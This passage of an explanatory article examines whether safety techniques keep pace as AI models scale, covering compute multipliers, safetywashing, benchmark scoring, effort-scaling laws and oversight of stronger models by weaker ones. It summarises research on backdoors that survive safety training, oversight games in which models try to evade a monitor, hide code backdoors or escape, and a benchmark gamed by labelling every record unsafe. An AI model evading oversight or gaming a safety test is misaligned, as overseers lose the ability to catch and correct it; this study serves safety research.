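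The mathematics results are more direct evidence of how multipliers change with scale. On these problems, recent improvements came mainly at high compute, with little sign of progress at low compute, as one would expect if new methods help large training runs more. However, Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period they studied. Small models can improve this much without better methods at low compute if developers train them on far more text, which uses more compute. Comparisons of public models can't separate the effects of better methods and more training text as well as a controlled experiment can.

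### What to report with a multiplier

A researcher who publishes a compute multiplier can make it much safer to use by following five steps:

1. Name the reference algorithm and the performance measure, and tune both methods equally thoroughly. If the reference is an old method, also compare the technique with the best current alternative.
2. Measure the multiplier at three or more scales that span at least two orders of magnitude of compute.
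3. Publish the CEG function, with an interval at each tested scale and another for how fast the multiplier changes with compute. Say which method's compute it is a function of.
4. State the tested range for both methods and label anything outside it as an extrapolation.
5. Leave the largest pair of models out of the fit, predict their multiplier and report how far off the prediction was.

Much of this takes little compute compared with the largest runs. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, when training text grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million or 1,024 models with 34 million. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives an example of the fourth step by noting that all its efficiency estimates based on an optimizer's own curve lie within the observed range of losses, while two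 of its estimates based on a shared curve are extrapolations.

For the transformer and the LSTM, a report that followed this approach would give the two measured multipliers (7.9 and 29) with their losses, the multiplier's growth rate per tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, and the size of the largest model. It would list 3,360 separately as an extrapolation, with its anchored range.

The fifth step is the most expensive but gives the best evidence of how far the results extend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding out some compute budgets for this purpose and checking whether the errors show a pattern, which could mean that the slope is changing. Researchers can use the size of the miss to roughly estimate the error in longer forecasts. If the prediction is off by a factor of 1.2 at ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and the cause is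 a wrong exponent ratio, the error will be about 2.5-fold after five orders of magnitude. One accurate prediction could be luck, so researchers who plan to extrapolate that far should hold out more than one scale.

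## Whether a multiplier shows that safety is keeping pace

A safety technique's multiplier compares models that use the technique with models that don't. Even if a developer measures it at several scales, it doesn't show whether the larger models are as safe as the smaller ones. To find that out, the developer has to compare the models that use the technique with each other across scales.

Safety keeps pace over a range of training compute if a stated safety measure does not get worse for the treated models as their base models grow. The choice of measure matters because safety tests often disagree, so a model series can keep pace on one measure and fall behind on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same capability tend to produce similar rankings, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often don't, possibly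 because concepts like fairness or honesty cover several different things.

### How the multiplier relates to the trend

Let u(C) be the safety score of an untreated model trained with compute C, with higher scores meaning safer, and let t(C) be the score of a treated one. By the definition of the multiplier m(C),

t(C) = u(m(C) × C)

If untreated models get safer with scale, treated models get less safe only when m(C) × C falls, meaning the multiplier shrinks by more than a factor of 10 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the multiplier drops from 100 to 20 as compute grows tenfold, the larger treated model is still safer. If it drops to 5, the larger treated model is less safe, even though the technique helps at both sizes.

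If untreated models get less safe with scale, a helpful technique has a multiplier below 1, because it makes a model as safe as a smaller untreated one. With a constant multiplier of 0.1, a treated model is as safe as an untreated one with a tenth of the compute, so treated models still get less safe with scale. Their safety score would hold steady only if the multiplier fell tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

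The table shows a technique that always adds 10 points to a safety score. The untreated model scores 60 at C0, and its score changes by a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute:

| Change in untreated score per tenfold compute | Multiplier | Treated score at C0 | Treated score at 100 × C0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| +1 | 10 billion | 70 | 72 |
| 0 | undefined | 70 | 70 |
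| −1 | 1/(10 billion) | 70 | 68 |
| −10 | 0.1 | 70 | 50 |

The technique helps equally in every row. Safety keeps pace in the first three rows, including the one where the multiplier is undefined. A multiplier is easy to interpret only in rows like the first, where compute clearly improves the score without the technique.

### Which safety scores rise with scale

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, provide evidence on how common each case is. They combined the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability and by training compute. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The table gives some of the correlations with compute for chat models:

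| Safety measure | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.83 |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.03 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.15 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.91 |

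Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. A developer could use those scores to present an ordinary increase in model size as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

The last row must be treated separately because the capability itself is the danger. When developers filter a subject out of the training data, as in the token-filtering experiments, safety keeps pace only if larger filtered models know no more about that subject than smaller ones.

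These correlations are a rough guide to baseline curves. The chat models came from many developers and had already received different kinds of safety training, so the trend mixes the effects of scale and safety training. Base models showed a similar pattern on some measures. For example, the correlation between their sycophancy scores and capability was about −0.66, nearly the same as for chat models.

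A correlation near zero can also hide opposite trends. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no general relationship between model size and resistance to attacks. But larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, while larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models were less safe. The same technique could therefore have a multiplier above 1 in one family and below 1 in another. According to the paper, though, the families' safety training isn't directly comparable.

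Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee a usable multiplier, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. In *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors notes that scores can follow capability closely while hardly varying. A targeted technique would then easily have a larger effect than scale, and its multiplier would be enormous, as in the second row of the first table.

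*aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety generally improves with model size up to about 4 billion parameters, with diminishing returns beyond that. It attributes most of the differences between models to their post-training. A multiplier measured below 4 billion parameters might have no equivalent above that size.

Later work on AI agents shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. Across 20 models, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records judged correctly. That second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models tested, so the result also changed greatly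 as more models were added.

Some models could also raise their headline score on R-Judge by labeling every record unsafe. This strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree. If a treatment made one of the five label every record unsafe, that model's score would rise even though it no longer distinguished between the records. If larger untreated models scored higher than smaller ones, the treatment would then have a multiplier above 1.

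### What a tenfold gain is worth in years

Even a valid, constant multiplier provides only a fixed head start. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a multiplier of m is worth

years gained = log m / log g

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, based on models released up to May 2024. At those rates, multipliers have these values:

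| Yearly growth in training compute | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 5× | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

If compute grows fivefold a year, a technique with a multiplier of 10 makes today's model as safe as a model built 1.4 years from now without the technique. Next year's model, if it also uses the technique, will have the same 1.4-year lead. The lead doesn't grow, because the developer has already used the technique.

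The growth rate of compute is uncertain too. For the period after February 2022, Epoch AI's central estimate was 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. A tenfold gain would equal 5.7 years of growth at the lowest rate in that interval and 11 months at the highest. Better pretraining methods also make base models more capable. If they multiply effective compute by 3 each year while compute itself grows fivefold, and safety depends on effective compute, the tenfold gain equals only about 10 months of growth.

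A head start is useful when scale improves safety, but it only postpones the problem when scale makes safety worse. If the multiplier is 0.1 and compute grows fivefold a year, today's treated model is as safe as an untreated one from 1.4 years ago, and in 1.4 years treated models will be as unsafe as today's untreated ones.

### Replacing techniques as models grow

The decline of any single multiplier might not matter, because researchers keep improving and replacing their methods. This is common in capabilities research. Davidson and colleagues note that several papers improved on chain-of-thought prompting, and that checking each step of a mathematical solution improved on checking only the final answer. They also think some gains can happen only once. Majority voting, for example, is an obvious way to choose among answers, and there may not be a much better one.

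The survey's multiplier estimates exclude benchmarks of fairness, alignment and safety, so they can't show whether safety techniques are improving as fast as capabilities.

If untreated models get less safe with scale and compute grows fivefold a year, developers would need to replace safety techniques fast enough to gain another factor of 5 each year to stay level. Over five years, that is a factor of about 3,000. The pooled historical estimate for language-model pretraining methods was about a factor of 3 a year. Replacing a technique also gains less than the new one's multiplier suggests. If one technique makes a model as safe as an untreated model with a tenth of its compute, and its successor makes that a twentieth, switching gains only a factor of 2, which offsets about five months of compute growth.

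A few direct comparisons support the optimist. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 models on pairs of better and worse answers. One is the standard form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The other, Staged-Competence, trains on the pairs in a planned order. On unfamiliar prompts, the new method's advantage in harmful responses grew with model size:

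| Model size | Reduction in harmful responses compared with standard DPO |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 1.6 points |
| 4 billion | 13 points |
| 8 billion | 29 points |

The advantage grew because the models trained with standard DPO became much less safe as they got larger. With the new method, harmful responses stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes, so safety roughly kept pace. Yet if we measure compute by model size, the new method's multiplier at 8 billion parameters is below 0.5, because that model was safer than the 4-billion-parameter model trained with standard DPO. The result comes from a single training run at each size, so it needs repeating.

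*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a method that inserts reflections on safety into the pretraining text. Attacks succeeded less often against models trained this way than against the alternatives at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the success rate stayed low as size increased. On a separate test of classifying content as safe or unsafe, models with ordinary post-training improved quickly with scale and narrowed the gap. The method's relative advantage can therefore shrink on one measure while safety keeps pace on another.

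Commercial models provide a less controlled test. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares sycophancy scores (higher is more sycophantic) across two generations of Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Both models improved, and Pro went from more sycophantic than Flash to slightly less. Successful replacement would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only two models per generation, and the study could not confirm what Google had changed in training.

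Changing the trend's direction would help more than any constant multiplier, because safety would then improve as developers scale up. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest judging new techniques partly by whether they make safety rise with scale. If a technique does this, researchers can move on to problems that larger models will still have.

Replacement works only for failures that someone has noticed. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behavior, but safety training without knowledge of the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes. A developer who measured only known failures could see a perfect score while hidden ones accumulated.

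### The effort needed to stay level

Keeping a safety score steady could also become too expensive. Canale uses a definition of keeping pace based on cost. For each risk, B is the effort needed to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target, such as an attack success rate below 10%:

B(N) = a × N^α

Effort here can mean safety-training data or compute. If α is about 1, effort grows in proportion to the model, and Canale counts safety as keeping pace. Scaling helps if α is below 1, and the developer accumulates "alignment debt" if it is above 1.

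The two definitions can conflict. Suppose α is 1.5 and a developer makes its model 100 times larger. Reaching the same safety target then takes 1,000 times the effort. If the developer makes that effort, the safety score hasn't worsened, but by Canale's definition the developer is falling behind. Using 1 as the threshold also assumes a budget proportional to model size. If the budget instead grows with training compute, and training text grows in proportion to the model, the budget rises by a factor of 10,000 and the safety effort takes up a smaller share of it.

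The exponents Canale measured are mostly encouraging. In a reanalysis of published experiments on training text classifiers to withstand attacks, the compute needed to reach the target grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about the model's own dispositions. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, but that estimate was too uncertain to classify.

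However, the slopes for false answers and risky dispositions rose toward 1 among the largest models. Such a rise is to be expected when total effort is the sum of several power laws, because the steepest one eventually dominates. Suppose two risks require equal effort at size N0, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. The combined exponent is 0.85 at N0 but about 1.17 for a model 100 times larger. A researcher who fitted a line near N0 would conclude that scaling helps, even though the developer would accumulate debt at larger sizes.

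Canale used one training method per risk, relied on inexpensive fine-tuning and tests with two possible answers, and made no claim about current frontier models. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure the trend in safety directly, without first converting a technique's benefit into pretraining compute.

### Overseers that are weaker than the models they check

Much of the effort goes into judging what models do. As models become more capable than the people and systems that supervise them, those judgments may become less reliable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehavior, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

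p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the two players' ratings in that game. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, using public ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

The expected curve of skill at the game against model ability is flat at both ends and rises roughly in a straight line between them. Models at the low end can't play the game at all, and models at the high end already play as well as possible, so further ability doesn't help. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game.

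In the four games meant to resemble oversight, the slopes differed. Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in a hidden-role game (Mafia), debates before a judge and a simulated escape attempt (Wargames), but less in a game about hiding backdoors in code. If the overseer and the model it checks improve equally in general ability, oversight therefore gets better in the first three games and worse in the last. If each point of general ability raises the Houdini's rating by half a point more than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning an even contest falls to 36% after both gain 200 points of general ability.

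A larger gap makes oversight harder. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first trusted overseer. They allowed intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one and then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. With the best number of steps, the estimates were:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
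|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The main debate test also used TruthfulQA. More capable models score higher on it anyway, so stronger judges may have done better partly because they already knew more of the answers.

An improved oversight method has the same limitation as a constant multiplier. If it adds 100 points to the Guard's rating, the Guard's chance of success in an even contest rises from 50% to 64%, but a 100-point rise in the Houdini's rating cancels the gain. Once a Guard reaches the flat part of the curve at its upper limit, more training compute doesn't improve it, so a compute multiplier for better oversight would be undefined. The estimates at 400 points assume that neither side reaches such a limit.

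The percentages are poor forecasts for real systems because the games are simple and the researchers instructed the models to misbehave instead of training them to. The more general result is that oversight depends on the gap and both slopes, and a multiplier measured on one model shows none of these.

### Triggers based on effective compute

Some developers have used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) set the figure at twofold, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for sixfold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, is a rewrite built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

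If a rule requires a test each time effective compute grows fourfold, a wrong multiplier changes the date of the test. Suppose a developer adopts a new method without using more compute, and credits it with a multiplier of 2, based on small models, when the true figure at full scale is 5. A test is due immediately, but the developer waits until its training compute has doubled, which takes about five months at fivefold yearly growth. If it credits the method with 5 and the true figure is 2, it tests five months early. An early test wastes some money and staff time, while a late one leaves a more capable model unexamined. Anthropic's first policy limited the delay by also requiring tests every three months.

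Effective compute can also be defined as the compute an optimally trained reference model would need to perform equally well, rather than as actual compute times a multiplier. The two definitions can give different results for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but according to DeepMind's loss formula it performs like an optimally trained model with half that compute, so the choice of definition alone changes its effective compute by a factor of 2. This matters for borderline cases such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic described in 2024 as more capable than its earlier Opus model but below the fourfold threshold.

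An average multiplier can miss gains in the ability the tests are meant to measure. Fine-tuning a model on laboratory procedures might barely change its overall performance but make it much better at chemistry. A trigger based on general effective compute would not be reached, so the developer would need a separate multiplier for each dangerous subject.

### Safety buffers

Tests can also become outdated after a model's release, because users and other companies find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. They also propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous.

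The size of the buffer depends on how much later enhancements will add. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and the log-odds of success rise by one for every tenfold increase in compute. If the developer expects later enhancements to have a combined multiplier of 10, protections should start at 27%:

| True multiplier of later enhancements | Where protections should start | Effect of starting at 27% |
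|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 1 year too early |
| 10 | 27% | on time |
| 60 | 14% | 13 months too late |

The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold each year. If the gain grows with scale, the bottom row could apply to a developer who measured a multiplier of 10 on small models.

The buffer a test provides also depends on how quickly success rises with compute. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. On the curve above, going from 10% to 50% success takes about 160 times as much compute, so the rule provides a 160-fold buffer compared with requiring 50%. If the log-odds of success rose twice as fast with compute, the buffer would be only about 13-fold.

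Developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can block risky enhancements. They lose that option once they publish the model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model cheaply.

Most published multipliers are also the wrong kind of estimate for setting a buffer. A lower bound, such as "more than 67 times" the compute, is a cautious estimate for showing that an enhancement works, but a cautious buffer needs an upper bound, which the two-model comparison can't provide. Near a ceiling or on a flat baseline, there may be no finite upper bound, so a developer would do better to set the buffer in test points, based on how much recent enhancements have raised its largest models' scores.
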